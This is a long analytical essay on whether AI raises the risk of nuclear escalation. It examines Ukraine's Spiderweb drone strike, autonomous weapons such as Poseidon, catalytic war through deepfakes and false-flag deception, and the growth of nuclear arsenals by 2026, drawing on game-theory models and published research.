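On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked bases that housed some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. One of the bases was more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The SBU had smuggled small drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on trucks. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that the SBU got Russian drivers, who did not know what they were carrying, to park near the bases. The cabin roofs then opened by remote control and 117 drones took off.

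Ukraine initially claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) compared videos with satellite images taken before and after the attack, and counted 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. The 12 were seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) gives the same losses and finds no evidence that Ukraine destroyed any Tu-160s, Russia's other heavy bomber. American officials quoted in Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) thought the drones had hit as many as 20 aircraft and destroyed around 10.

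Russia lost seven heavy bombers in the attack, about 10 to 12 per cent of its heavy bomber fleet but only about 1 per cent of its missiles and bombers for delivering strategic nuclear weapons. The first figure is based on estimates cited in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025), which imply a fleet of 60 to 73 heavy bombers. The second is based on the total of about 700 missiles and bombers given in Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*

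Humans planned the operation, chose the targets and, from public evidence, appear to have flown most of the drones. The pilots worked remotely over Russia's mobile phone networks. ArduPilot, a free autopilot program, kept the drones stable despite signal delays and could fly them to preset points. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads detonated automatically at their designated targets.

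CSIS thinks image-recognition software, perhaps trained on Soviet bombers in a Ukrainian museum, probably helped with aiming, but notes that nobody has publicly confirmed an autonomous strike. Horowitz writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future Drone Warfare* that autopilots have existed for decades, while the use of AI to continue a mission after losing contact is only beginning. The US-based Institute for the Study of War, cited in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI to find*, judged at the time that neither Russia nor Ukraine was yet using AI drones at scale.

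Spiderweb is strong evidence that cheap drones can reach nuclear-capable forces deep inside a large country, but it provides little evidence about AI, because the operation depended mainly on smuggling, good intelligence and aircraft parked in the open. The drones also did not have to search for the bombers, which were at known airfields.

### Why Russia did not use nuclear weapons

Three days after the attack, President Vladimir Putin told President Donald Trump "very strongly" that Russia would respond, according to Trump's account in *Trump says Putin told him Russia will respond to Ukrainian drone attack* (Arhirova and Price, 2025). The response was conventional. 19FortyFive's commentary *The Real Reason Putin Won’t Use Nuclear Weapons in Ukraine* treats a barrage of 499 drones and missiles as part of the retaliation. But it also reports that Russia launched 479 on 31 May, the day before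 Spiderweb, so the size of the later barrage does not prove that it was a response.

Starchak argues that Russia showed nuclear restraint because its bombers had in practice become conventional weapons. Russia had used them to fire conventional missiles at Syria and then Ukraine, which made them a realistic target. They were also the least important part of the nuclear force. Missile Matters argues that Russia relies on submarines and road-mobile missiles to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and probably does not expect its bombers to survive one. Destroying a missile submarine in port would have been much more serious.

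Russia's published doctrine, revised in November 2024, did not require a nuclear response either. It allows nuclear use after damage to key facilities that could disrupt nuclear retaliation, a condition that Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine, Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons* traces to the 2020 version. Losing 1 per cent of the delivery force hardly meets that condition. The text quoted in Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* also covers a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the Russian border, but the Spiderweb drones took off inside Russia rather than flying across the border.

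Politics may have made escalation less likely. A Kremlin aide quoted in the BBC's *Putin will seek revenge for Ukraine drone attack, warns Trump* said Trump told Putin that the United States had received no warning of the attack. If Putin believed him, he had less reason to see Spiderweb as the first move in an American attack. The French research institute Ifri (2025) already considered limited Russian nuclear use very unlikely and thought that Trump's policy towards Russia made it even less likely.

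Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council concludes more broadly that analysts exaggerate the risk of nuclear escalation after conventional attacks on nuclear forces, and he calls the idea of overwhelming pressure to escalate "empirically unsupported". Spiderweb refutes the view that any such attack leads automatically to nuclear war. But Acton claims only that these attacks create a risk, and his mechanism requires the victim to fear for its ability to retaliate. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have followed up with a disarming strike. Massa also accepts that a state might turn to nuclear weapons if it were losing a large part of its arsenal.

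Ukraine's use of AI-enabled drones against Russian early-warning radar, which SIPRI mentions, is closer to Acton's case. Russia did not respond to those attacks with nuclear weapons either, although losing part of its warning system could have made it more afraid of an American strike. This is some evidence against the entanglement argument, but Russia was not at war with the United States, the only country that could have exploited the gap on a large scale.

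Russia's restraint in June 2025 does not guarantee that it would respond the same way to another such attack. Russia had warned that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could lead to a nuclear response, and *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* emphasises that the warning did not stop Ukraine. Moscow may conclude that it must make its next warning more convincing. SIPRI already sees the mention of drones in Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine as a reaction to Ukrainian attacks. Starchak adds that Russia could compensate for the lost bombers by expanding other nuclear forces without outside inspection, which would give the United States a new reason to worry.

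### Acting on a false belief

Acton agrees with Johnson that a state's fear of being disarmed can be dangerous even if its rival can't disarm it. He says that fear of American hypersonic missiles could give Russia or China an incentive to use nuclear weapons first "even if that concern is wrong". Secrecy makes such errors hard to correct, because a state that can find its rival's submarines will not reveal how, and a state that can't find them has no convincing way to prove it.

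An attacker's false confidence is also dangerous. SIPRI warns that AI could embolden a state to attack a rival's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The attacker's software may do well in exercises against its own side's launchers, which use familiar vehicles and routines, but fail against the rival's launchers, whose crews are trying to hide.

A false belief can create pressure to act, but that pressure may not be strong enough to cause nuclear use. Suppose a government rates the harm of losing its arsenal to a surprise attack at 100, and the harm of a nuclear war that it starts itself at 80. It would gain by striking first only if it thought a surprise attack was more than 80 per cent likely. If it thought an attack was less likely than that, it would do better to disperse its missiles or raise their alert level. These less drastic steps can still frighten the other side, so a false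 belief could lead to a crisis through the security dilemma.

The threshold falls if leaders think a small nuclear strike would scare the attacker into stopping. If they rated the expected harm of that option at 40, a 40 per cent perceived chance of attack would be enough to justify it. Acton and colleagues consider such limited first use by Russia possible in extreme circumstances. A false belief about the enemy's weapons is therefore most dangerous when leaders also believe they can control a nuclear war.

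### Geist's reply

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, disputes the assumption that AI will make nuclear forces easy to find. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), he argues that AI can also improve deception and concealment, so the side hiding its forces may gain as much as the side searching for them. A defender could use AI to design better decoys, plan less predictable movements or produce false signals. SIPRI's observation that machine-learning systems are especially vulnerable to manipulation supports his argument, because the defender can exploit that weakness more when the attacker relies more on such systems.

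Modest improvements in concealment could greatly reduce an attacker's chance of destroying every launcher. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance against each launcher had a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. If better concealment reduced the chance against each launcher to 80 per cent, the chance of destroying all ten would fall to about 11 per cent. A cautious attacker who even suspected that concealment had improved this much might not try.

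Geist's reply is persuasive for forces that can move and hide, but Acton is mainly concerned with command and warning systems, many of which cannot. Large radars are fixed, and satellites follow predictable paths. Deception can also help the attacker, as when Ukraine disguised its launchers as cargo in Spiderweb.

Better concealment may also not remove the fear of a disarming strike. A state cannot be sure that its decoys work against sensors it knows nothing about, so it may remain afraid even when its forces are safe. In a crisis, a state that hides its missiles and sends out false signals may also look as though it is preparing to attack. Geist gives good reason to doubt that AI will make a disarming strike possible, but less reason to think that governments will feel secure or interpret each other's actions correctly.

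### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-armed underwater drone that, according to SIPRI, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. Putin presented it in 2018 as one of several weapons that could evade American missile defences. It is powered by a nuclear reactor, which Putin said Russia ran during a test in October 2025.

Poseidon is hard to assess because it could make a first strike less tempting but also weaken human control. It is poorly suited to a surprise attack on missile silos because it is slower than a missile and can reach only targets near the sea. Russia would probably use it to retaliate against ports and coastal cities. If Russian leaders trusted it to reach its targets, they would have less reason to launch other weapons on a doubtful warning.

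However, a weapon this slow might need to be recalled. At an assumed 100 kilometres an hour, it would take 60 hours to travel 6,000 kilometres, and two governments could agree to a ceasefire in that time. Radio signals penetrate seawater poorly, so a recall message might not get through. A recall system that worked easily would also be a weakness, because an enemy might learn to imitate the message. Recall matters less for a ballistic missile, because its half-hour flight leaves almost no time for diplomacy.

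The risks would be greater if Russia sent Poseidon out on patrol during a crisis, before deciding to attack. An American vessel, perhaps also uncrewed, might detect the drone without being able to tell whether it was waiting for orders or already attacking. Moscow could see sinking it as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces, but leaving it alone could mean losing a city. Unlike a crewed submarine, Poseidon has nobody aboard who could notice that something was wrong, surface and call home.

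A president who ordered Poseidon to attack would still be keeping any promise that humans will make the nuclear decision, even if no human could influence the weapon for the next 60 hours.

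## Disinformation and provocation by third parties

Secrecy and fear alone can lead a government to a false belief about its rival, but a third party could also plant such a belief in the hope that two nuclear-armed states will fight. The ways of doing this have to fool different people, which affects how likely they are to work, though Johnson treats most of them as one danger.

### Whom the deception has to fool

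Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive, whereas misinformation is passed on without that intent. Corrupted sensor data are false readings in a warning or surveillance system, caused by a fault or an intruder. A false-flag action is a real act, such as breaking into a computer network, that the perpetrator disguises as someone else's.

| Kind | Example | Whom it must deceive |
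|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | An official sends out a missile alert by mistake | The public, or a leader with no better source |
| Disinformation | A forged video shows generals planning an attack | The public, or an analyst who passes it to a leader |
| Corrupted sensor data | A warning system reports missiles that do not exist | A machine, then the officers who check it |
| False-flag action | An intruder in a command network leaves a rival's traces | The analysts who decide who did it, then the leader |

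Disinformation that fools only the public can still contribute to escalation, because leaders may feel forced by public pressure to act on a story they know is false. Johnson worries most about inexperienced leaders and about populists who treat social media as a measure of public opinion. The European Leadership Network reports that Indian and Pakistani leaders felt such pressure in their 2019 crisis. But governments can also resist it. In 2016, after an international tribunal ruled against China over the South China Sea, Chinese censors suppressed online calls for war with the Philippines.

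The material can also be true. In an essay excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment might lead to an increased* (2026), Herbert Lin says that scholars of the problem also count true but misleading information and provocative language as part of it. A genuine video of a missile convoy could cause alarm if someone reposted it years later as new.

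Deceiving a warning system is much harder. Futter, who studies cyber threats to nuclear weapons, quotes a commission that asked whether outsiders could make early-warning networks falsely report an attack. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this.

A state may blame its opponent for a third party's action even if the third party made no attempt to disguise itself. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes three ways a state could wrongly conclude its nuclear forces were under cyberattack. It could mistake spying for sabotage, malware could spread by accident from conventional to nuclear systems, or the state could blame its opponent for a third party's operation. In the last case, the third party might only have been spying for its own purposes.

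### Why catalytic war seemed unworkable

In a catalytic war, a third party attacks one nuclear power, the victim blames another, and the two destroy each other through retaliation and counter-retaliation. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction and remains unchanged. The idea dates from the late 1950s, when strategists worried about the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, and Donald Kobe set out a theory of it in 1962.

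Critics doubted that the third party could remain unharmed. It might be destroyed in the war it had started, and either superpower would almost certainly retaliate if it discovered the plot. Suppose a small state rated the benefit of ruining both superpowers at 10 and the harm of its own destruction at 1,000. Even if the plot were sure to succeed, a 1 per cent chance of discovery would cancel the benefit. The United States and the Soviet Union also improved their warning systems and their communications with each other, which made them harder to trick.

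### Johnson's revision

In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, Johnson changes who might trigger a catalytic war and how. Terrorists, criminals or hired hackers may have no territory to retaliate against, and some might welcome the destruction. They only need to make one nuclear-armed state believe that another is about to attack. They do not need a nuclear weapon, which experts think they are extremely unlikely to obtain.

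Johnson also broadens the definition of catalytic escalation to cover any process in which a third party draws nuclear-armed rivals into a war or makes an existing conflict larger or more intense. This makes catalytic escalation more common simply because more events qualify. A forged video that leads two governments to exchange threats would count, even if neither came close to using a nuclear weapon.

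The Modern War Institute essay retells three of the article's four fictional scenarios:

- A non-state group carries out a cyber operation against two rival states, and each thinks the other did it. One of them, expecting an attack, strikes first.
- During a crisis, a third party floods social media and public mapping sites with false evidence that one state is moving its mobile nuclear missiles. The other state cannot check the reports in time and launches what it believes is a pre-emptive strike.
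- A state hires hackers to forge a video of another country's commanders planning a first strike on a third country. The hackers leak it into the third country's AI-assisted intelligence system. That country attacks, and the falsely accused state escalates in turn.

The essay omits the scenario in which insurgents fly a swarm of small drones over a state's territory. The state blames the insurgents' foreign sponsor and takes the swarm as a sign that the sponsor plans to attack.

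Johnson assumes in all these scenarios that the rivals are already in a crisis, that they have unequal information, and that the operation is technically possible or soon will be. The scenarios illustrate what could happen under conditions that favour the provocateur, but cannot show how often those conditions occur. They also move from a false belief to an attack in a sentence or two, although most opportunities to discover the deception would come in between. Johnson acknowledges in the second scenario that software might expose the forgery or that the accused state might reassure its rival privately.

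The first scenario is what Johnson calls a "double-sided catalytic attack", in which each victim blames the other. If it succeeds, it is more dangerous than a one-sided deception, because both governments are frightened and neither can calm the other. But the provocateur has to fool two sets of investigators. Each government also knows that it did not attack the other, so if its rival complains of a similar intrusion at the same time, a third party becomes a plausible explanation. The governments would have to compare evidence to confirm this, and in a crisis they might refuse to reveal what they know about their own networks.

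### What has to go right for the provocateur

A provocateur must succeed at every step between the lie and the war:

| Step | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| Get the lie in front of someone who matters | Separate networks, or staff who ignore anonymous material |
| Convince the experts | Comparison with satellite images, intercepts and the rival's usual behaviour |
| Make the rival look responsible | Forensic work, or evidence from the rival |
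| Avoid discovery until leaders act | A slower decision |
| Get a leader to attack rather than wait or raise the alert level | Nuclear forces that would survive a first strike |
| Get the other side to retaliate | A quick admission of error, or a direct line between leaders |

If the steps were independent and each had an even chance of success, the plot would succeed about 1.6 per cent of the time. AI would probably help most with the first two steps. If it raised the chance of success at each to 90 per cent, the plot would succeed about 5 per cent of the time. Even if AI made both certain, the figure would be only about 6 per cent, because the remaining steps depend on how governments behave.

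These invented numbers could understate the danger. The steps are not independent, since a crisis that makes leaders more likely to believe a lie also makes them more likely to attack. A provocateur could also try repeatedly. With fifty independent attempts, each with a 1.6 per cent chance of success, at least one would be more likely than not to succeed. In practice, though, each exposed attempt would make the next one harder.

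### An invented threat and a mistaken alert

In December 2016, a website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened to attack Pakistan with nuclear weapons if Pakistan interfered in Syria. The Pakistani defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, warned Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the report was false.

This case shows that a crude fake story can reach a senior minister and provoke a public nuclear warning without the use of AI. The fake article attributed the threat to a man who was no longer Israel's defence minister, so a quick search would have raised doubts. But the two countries were not in a military crisis, and there is no sign that either prepared its nuclear forces. Johnson's article overstates what happened when it describes a "tit-for-tat" exchange of inflammatory rhetoric, because Israel responded with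 a correction. He also offers no evidence that the website meant to start a war. The case therefore supports the first steps of the catalytic argument but provides little evidence about the later ones.

On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent an alert to phones across the state warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The employee had mistaken a drill for a real attack. The American military knew within minutes there was no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones, longer than a land-based missile takes to fly between Russia and the United States.

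Johnson suggests that North Korea might imitate this false alarm to cause mass confusion. The incident shows that one false message from a trusted source can frighten many people and that corrections can be slow. But it was an honest mistake in a civilian system and did not deceive the military warning system, so it is weak evidence that a false public alert could lead to a nuclear launch.

Disinformation could also alarm a state indirectly, by fooling its adversary into acting. Johnson reports that in 2017, fake phone and social media alerts ordered American military and defence personnel to leave South Korea. No evacuation followed, but if people had obeyed, North Korea would have seen a real evacuation and might have taken it as a sign that the United States was about to attack.

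### When provocation leads to conflict

*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) uses game theory to model when an extremist can push two countries into conflict. Each country's leader chooses to be aggressive or restrained without knowing how reluctant the other is to be aggressive. Before they choose, an extremist from one country sends a public message. Both leaders know that the extremist wants his own country to be aggressive and the other to be restrained.

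The result depends on whether one side's aggression makes aggression more or less attractive to the other. Suppose a leader loses 4 points for being aggressive. In the first game below, a leader who is restrained while the rival is aggressive loses heavily. The second is the game of chicken, in which the greatest harm comes when both sides are aggressive.

| Leader's choice | Rival's choice | Payoff when aggression encourages aggression | Payoff in chicken |
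|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Aggressive | −4 | −4 |
| Aggressive | Restrained | −2 | 2 |
| Restrained | Aggressive | −6 | −2 |
| Restrained | Restrained | 0 | 0 |

In the first game, the leader does better by being aggressive if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be aggressive. A provocation that raises the leader's estimate of that likelihood from 40 to 60 per cent therefore makes a restrained leader aggressive. In chicken, the same change leads the leader to switch from aggression to restraint.

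Let *d* be the harm of being restrained while the rival is aggressive, *μ* the benefit of being aggressive while the rival is restrained, *c* the cost of aggression, and *p* the probability that the rival is aggressive. A leader gains *μ* − *c* + (*d* − *μ*)*p* by choosing aggression over restraint. If *d* is greater than *μ*, fear of the rival makes aggression more attractive, and a hostile extremist can increase the risk of conflict. If *d* is smaller, fear makes aggression less attractive, and the extremist has no influence.

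In the model, an extremist can provoke the other country even though his aims are public, because he knows how his own country's leader thinks. He provokes the other country only when his leader is wavering, meaning the leader would normally be restrained but would become aggressive if he expected aggression. The other country understands this and prepares for a fight, which makes the wavering leader aggressive too.

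The effect can be large. Suppose *d* is 6, *μ* is 2, and each leader's cost of aggression is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The model's equations then imply that, without an extremist, both countries are restrained 44 per cent of the time and both are aggressive 11 per cent of the time. With an extremist, the figures are about 36 and 18 per cent, although a provocation occurs only about 10 per cent of the time. Even the extremist's silence makes both sides more aggressive, because it suggests that his leader is not one of the waverers, who would otherwise have been peaceful.

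Leaders cannot easily agree to ignore provocations. Each has a reason to urge the other to show restraint, whatever he plans to do himself, so neither can trust the other's appeal. A leader who does nothing may also look weak to his own public. If looking weak lowers a leader's payoff by 1 point in this example, the chance that the provoked country becomes aggressive rises from 60 to 70 per cent.

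Baliga and Sjöström's model supports Johnson's focus on crises. In the model, an extremist who does not know his own leader's temperament is more likely to benefit from provocation when tensions are already high. When tensions are low, he may only make the other country more aggressive while his own stays restrained.

But in this model everyone knows who the extremist is and what he wants, so it does not describe a false-flag operation. Baliga and Sjöström say that provocateurs gain extra power when others cannot tell their actions from those of the country's top leaders. Their example is the American naval patrols sent into the Tonkin Gulf in 1965 to provoke a North Vietnamese attack. After the 2008 terrorist attack in Mumbai, by contrast, Indian officials distinguished Pakistan's civilian government from its military intelligence agency, which they suspected of involvement.

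It is unclear whether fear makes nuclear-armed rivals more aggressive or more restrained. In a later model, *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2016) finds that fear of a rival's aggression encourages restraint when conflict would be very destructive. Nuclear war is about as destructive as conflict can be, which suggests that a provocateur would usually fail to start one. A provocateur might still cause smaller steps. Putting missiles on alert does little harm compared with being caught unprepared, so one side's alert could easily lead to the other's. Provocation may therefore be more likely to deepen a crisis than to trigger a nuclear strike directly.

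### Whether AI makes provocation cheaper

In the past, the groups most able to deceive a nuclear-armed state were mostly governments, which had a lot to lose if caught, while groups with little to lose usually lacked the skill. AI would matter most if it gave that skill to groups with little to lose. Johnson predicts that it will, but he explicitly does not examine which groups would want a nuclear war, so his article can't be used to estimate how many potential provocateurs there are.

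AI has made forgery easier. Byman, Gao and colleagues write in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023) that almost any party to a conflict can now produce realistic fake audio, video and text of enemy leaders. In 2025 an impostor imitated the voice of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to foreign ministers and other officials, which shows that forgers can try to reach officials directly instead of going through the public. The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes and nuclear weapons* cites the use of deepfakes against senior officials as a reason international rules on AI are urgently needed.

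Experiments have found that AI systems can also shift people's political opinions by talking with them. But we can't infer from this whether AI could persuade a government to start a war. People can change their opinions alone and with little at stake, while a false report about nuclear missiles would have to pass checks by people who have other sources and strong reasons to doubt it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, but success in these tests would not show that a model could break into a nuclear command network. An attacker would also need to know about equipment, procedures and backups that governments keep secret, and to make the intrusion look like the work of the target country's rival.

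Research on deepfakes and nuclear warning has so far consisted mainly of arguments. In her *Foreign Affairs* essay *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) warns that accidental nuclear use is as likely as it was during the Cold War. According to Detector Media's summary, *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat*, she argues that convincing fakes and automated early-warning systems could together lead leaders to make fatal mistakes. Lin (2026), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, uses three hypothetical scenarios to illustrate how AI could amplify disinformation, overload analysts and leave less time for decisions. Both identify plausible dangers, but hypothetical scenarios and past false alarms do not show how often a deepfake would mislead a nuclear-armed government.

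### Secret sources, old tricks and distrust

Governments can check what they see online against their own intelligence. The United States, for example, could compare a video of Russian missiles leaving their base with its own satellite images and intercepted communications. This is probably the best reason to doubt Johnson's second scenario, at least for the largest powers. States with few satellites have less to check a video against, and neighbouring states have less time to check it. Secret intelligence also offers less protection if the forgery enters through it, as in Johnson's third scenario, or if the forgery concerns a private conversation that satellites cannot see.

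Deception in war is also very old, as Byman and colleagues acknowledge, and governments have long experience with forged documents and double agents. More people can now produce a good forgery, but this matters less if governments distrust material of unknown origin, however well made.

Growing distrust could make leaders more cautious. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a rival is planning an attack. If there is a plan, a genuine recording of it will leak 10 per cent of the time, and forgers produce a similar recording 1 per cent of the time whether there is a plan or not. A leader who sees a recording should then think an attack plan about 10 per cent likely. If forgeries become ten times as common, the figure falls to about 2 per cent, but only leaders who realise that forgeries have become more common will lower their estimates. A leader who still assumes the old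 rate will put the likelihood at about 10 per cent, roughly five times too high.

The same distrust can make a crisis harder to end. A leader who doubts every recording may also doubt a genuine video of missiles returning to base, or a call from the rival's president offering to stand down. So whether distrust prevents more wars than it causes depends partly on whether leaders have a way to reassure each other that both sides trust.

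### Authentication and provenance

Johnson recommends authentication codes among other safeguards, according to NTI's *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence*. These codes let a missile crew confirm that an order came from someone with the authority to give it. They defend well against a forged launch order, but not against a forged video that persuades a president to order a launch.

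In a provenance system, a camera or publisher digitally signs a video so that others can check where it came from and whether anyone has altered it since. This would help a government confirm that an official statement is genuine. It would not help much with the fake video in Johnson's third scenario, which is presented as a secret recording, because nobody would expect a leaked recording to carry an official signature. A signature also can't prove that the people in a genuine video were telling the truth.

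Software that detects forgeries could fill part of this gap, but Johnson expects it to lag behind the tools that make them. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Hany Farid that 100 to 1,000 times as many people work on manipulating content as on detecting it. Even a good detector may not change public opinion, since people tend to accept fakes that fit what they already believe.

A quick denial works best when the audience trusts the person who makes it. A Coda Story article about the nuclear dangers of synthetic data cites a 2022 deepfake that appeared to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to surrender. Zelenskyy soon posted a real video rejecting it, and his army kept fighting. A forged video of a rival's generals is harder to correct, because the deceived state is least likely to trust the people who know it is false.

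The accused state may therefore need to do more than deny responsibility. Johnson mentions that it could identify the real culprits and take military action against them, to show that it had not sponsored them. It could also let the victim inspect the missiles it was accused of moving. Both options take time, so they would help most if the victim's nuclear forces could survive an attack and its leaders could safely wait.

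## More than two nuclear powers

Posen and Johnson mostly describe crises between two rivals. Johnson's article on inadvertent escalation, for instance, names three pairs: the United States and China, India and Pakistan, and the United States and Russia. But the United States belongs to two of these pairs, and China is also India's rival, so a threat or reassurance meant for one government also affects others.

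### Counting rivalries instead of states

The number of nuclear-armed states is a poor measure of multipolarity, which depends on how rivalries are linked. Nine states form 36 pairs, but most, such as France and India, have no serious quarrel. Perhaps six pairs are hostile enough to matter: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea; India with Pakistan and China; and Russia with Britain and France, counted as one pair.

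Suppose each of these six pairs has a 1 per cent chance per year of a dangerous misreading, in which one side wrongly concludes that the other is about to attack. If the pairs are independent, the chance of no misreading in a year is 0.99⁶, or about 94.1 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 5.9 per cent. If all 36 pairs had the same 1 per cent risk, the chance of at least one would be about 30 per cent.

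Linked pairs are not independent, because a misreading in one can cause another in a neighbouring pair. If the chance of that is 1 in 4, the chance of at least one misreading in a year is still 5.9 per cent, because nothing can spread until the first has happened. But the chance of two or more rises from about 0.15 to about 1.6 per cent. Links can also raise the risk before any crisis begins. If arming against one rival frightens the others enough to raise each pair's risk from 1 to 1.5 per cent, the chance of at least one misreading rises to about 8.7 per cent.

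Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* contrasts today's nine nuclear-armed states with the two-sided Cold War. This somewhat exaggerates the change, since Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons by 1964, and Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969. The difference now is that more of the smaller nuclear powers have rivals of their own and forces that can reach those rivals.

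### The arsenals in 2026

SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and 4,012 of those were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles and could be launched within minutes. Nearly all of these still belonged to Russia or the United States.

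China's nuclear forces are changing fastest. SIPRI estimates, as reported by the New Indian Express, that China has a stockpile of about 620 warheads, up from 600 a year earlier and about 500 the year before that. This is only about 6 per cent of the world's stockpiled warheads, and on these estimates growth slowed in 2025. But China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and the US Department of Defense thinks it has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. According to American assessments, China's new early-warning satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch.

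Loaded silos and warning satellites would let China launch on warning, although it still promises not to use nuclear weapons first. SIPRI estimates that China has deployed up to 34 warheads, and says that China and India may now occasionally keep a few warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime. If the practice spread, both would lose some of the time that separate storage gives them to discover a mistake.

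New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and required both to exchange data and accept inspections, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Shortly before the treaty expired, Zatsepina (2026) wrote in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that no successor was in sight and that the major powers were entering their first period without formal limits since the early 1970s. Without the data exchanges, each side has fewer verified facts for checking its intelligence, including any AI-generated estimates.

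### Doubt about who caused an event

A country with a single nuclear rival has an obvious suspect for any unexplained attack, but a country with several may blame the wrong one. Suppose an American warning satellite stops working during a crisis with China. Analysts estimate a 60 per cent chance that China disabled it, a 25 per cent chance that Russia did, and a 15 per cent chance of a technical fault. China is the most likely culprit, but retaliation against it would still have a 40 per cent chance of punishing a country that had not attacked the satellite.

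The same doubt could also prevent escalation, because a president may think 60 per cent certainty is not enough to justify retaliation. Whether extra suspects make war more likely therefore depends on how much certainty leaders demand before they act, and they may demand less in a crisis. Extra suspects also give a third party more rivals to impersonate.

A missile fired from a submarine is harder to attribute than one fired from a known silo field. The New Indian Express reports that Chinese missile submarines are believed to be on near-continuous patrol, and that an Indian submarine may occasionally have carried about a dozen warheads, though SIPRI is uncertain about the Indian estimate. If both claims are right, a missile launched from the Indian Ocean could now have come from more countries than before.

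Machine learning may help least with the newest opponents. The United States and Russia have recorded each other's missile tests for decades, but they have recorded far fewer launches from India's submarines. A classifier that must choose among known types may assign an unfamiliar missile to the type it most resembles and report too much confidence in the match. Developers can reduce this problem by letting the software label a missile as unrecognised. Zatsepina adds that secrecy has left the data on past nuclear crises incomplete, so people may act on a recommendation without realising how much data is missing.

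### Measures aimed at one rival that alarm another

The security dilemma becomes harder to manage when a state has two rivals. Two nuclear powers can settle for equal arsenals, but three cannot each match the other two combined. Suppose the United States wants as many weapons as Russia and China combined, in case they act together, while Russia wants as many as the United States and China combined. If *A*, *R* and *C* are the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals, the first aim requires *A* to be at least *R* + *C*, and the second requires *R* to be at least *A* + *C*. Both can be true only if China has no weapons.

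A government that only wants to be able to retaliate needs enough weapons left after an attack to strike back, not as many as its rivals have. But a rival's larger arsenal can still threaten the government's ability to retaliate, particularly if the rival also has better sensors.

Nuclear build-ups in one country can affect others in turn, from the United States to China, India and Pakistan. China has expanded its nuclear forces largely with the United States in mind, but India faces those larger forces too. India's Agni-V missile has a range of more than 5,000 kilometres, enough to reach deep into China, and India has demonstrated that it can carry several warheads aimed at different targets. Even if India built the missile because of China, Pakistan now faces a better-armed India.

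The last link, from India to Pakistan, is less certain than the others. Pakistan's stockpile has stayed at about 170 warheads while India's has risen from about 180 to 190, although SIPRI expects Pakistan's to grow over the next decade. Pakistan also built its short-range Nasr missile to offset India's stronger conventional army, which it would have feared even if China had not expanded its arsenal. The effect can also shrink at each step. If each state responded to a rival's increase with half as many weapons, 100 extra American warheads would lead to 50 in China, 25 in India and about 12 in Pakistan.

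Linked rivalries can cause alarm within minutes as well as over years. The shortest route from American missile silos to North Korea crosses Russia. If the United States fired land-based missiles at North Korea, Russian officers would see them coming towards Russia and have to decide whether to believe Washington's explanation. A submarine could often avoid this by firing from a different direction.

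Rivals cannot easily assess each other's AI capabilities. A satellite can photograph a new silo, but it cannot show how well software finds mobile missiles. Johnson argues that technology affects escalation mainly by changing what states believe about the balance of power. If China overestimated American military AI, for example, it might conclude that its mobile missiles were no longer safe and keep more of its silo-based missiles ready to launch. India would then have to respond to the Chinese alert, even though the American capability that prompted it might not exist.

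Russia provides some evidence of such fears. According to Zatsepina, its leaders describe Western military AI as a threat and worry about falling behind both the United States and China. She argues that rivals may assume the worst about software they cannot inspect, including that it is part of a nuclear command system. However, official statements are weak evidence of what leaders privately believe, because warning about a foreign threat is also a way to win funding.

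### Weaker command systems and unequal adoption of AI

Johnson argued in a 2020 article that having less reliable sensors and communications, or leaders who trust fewer people, could make some nuclear-armed states more willing than others to automate. A regime that fears a coup might use automation to keep nuclear weapons under the control of a few trusted officials. He gives China, North Korea and Pakistan as possible examples. A state that doubts its weapons or command system would survive an attack might use automation to guarantee retaliation, and here his examples are North Korea and perhaps China.

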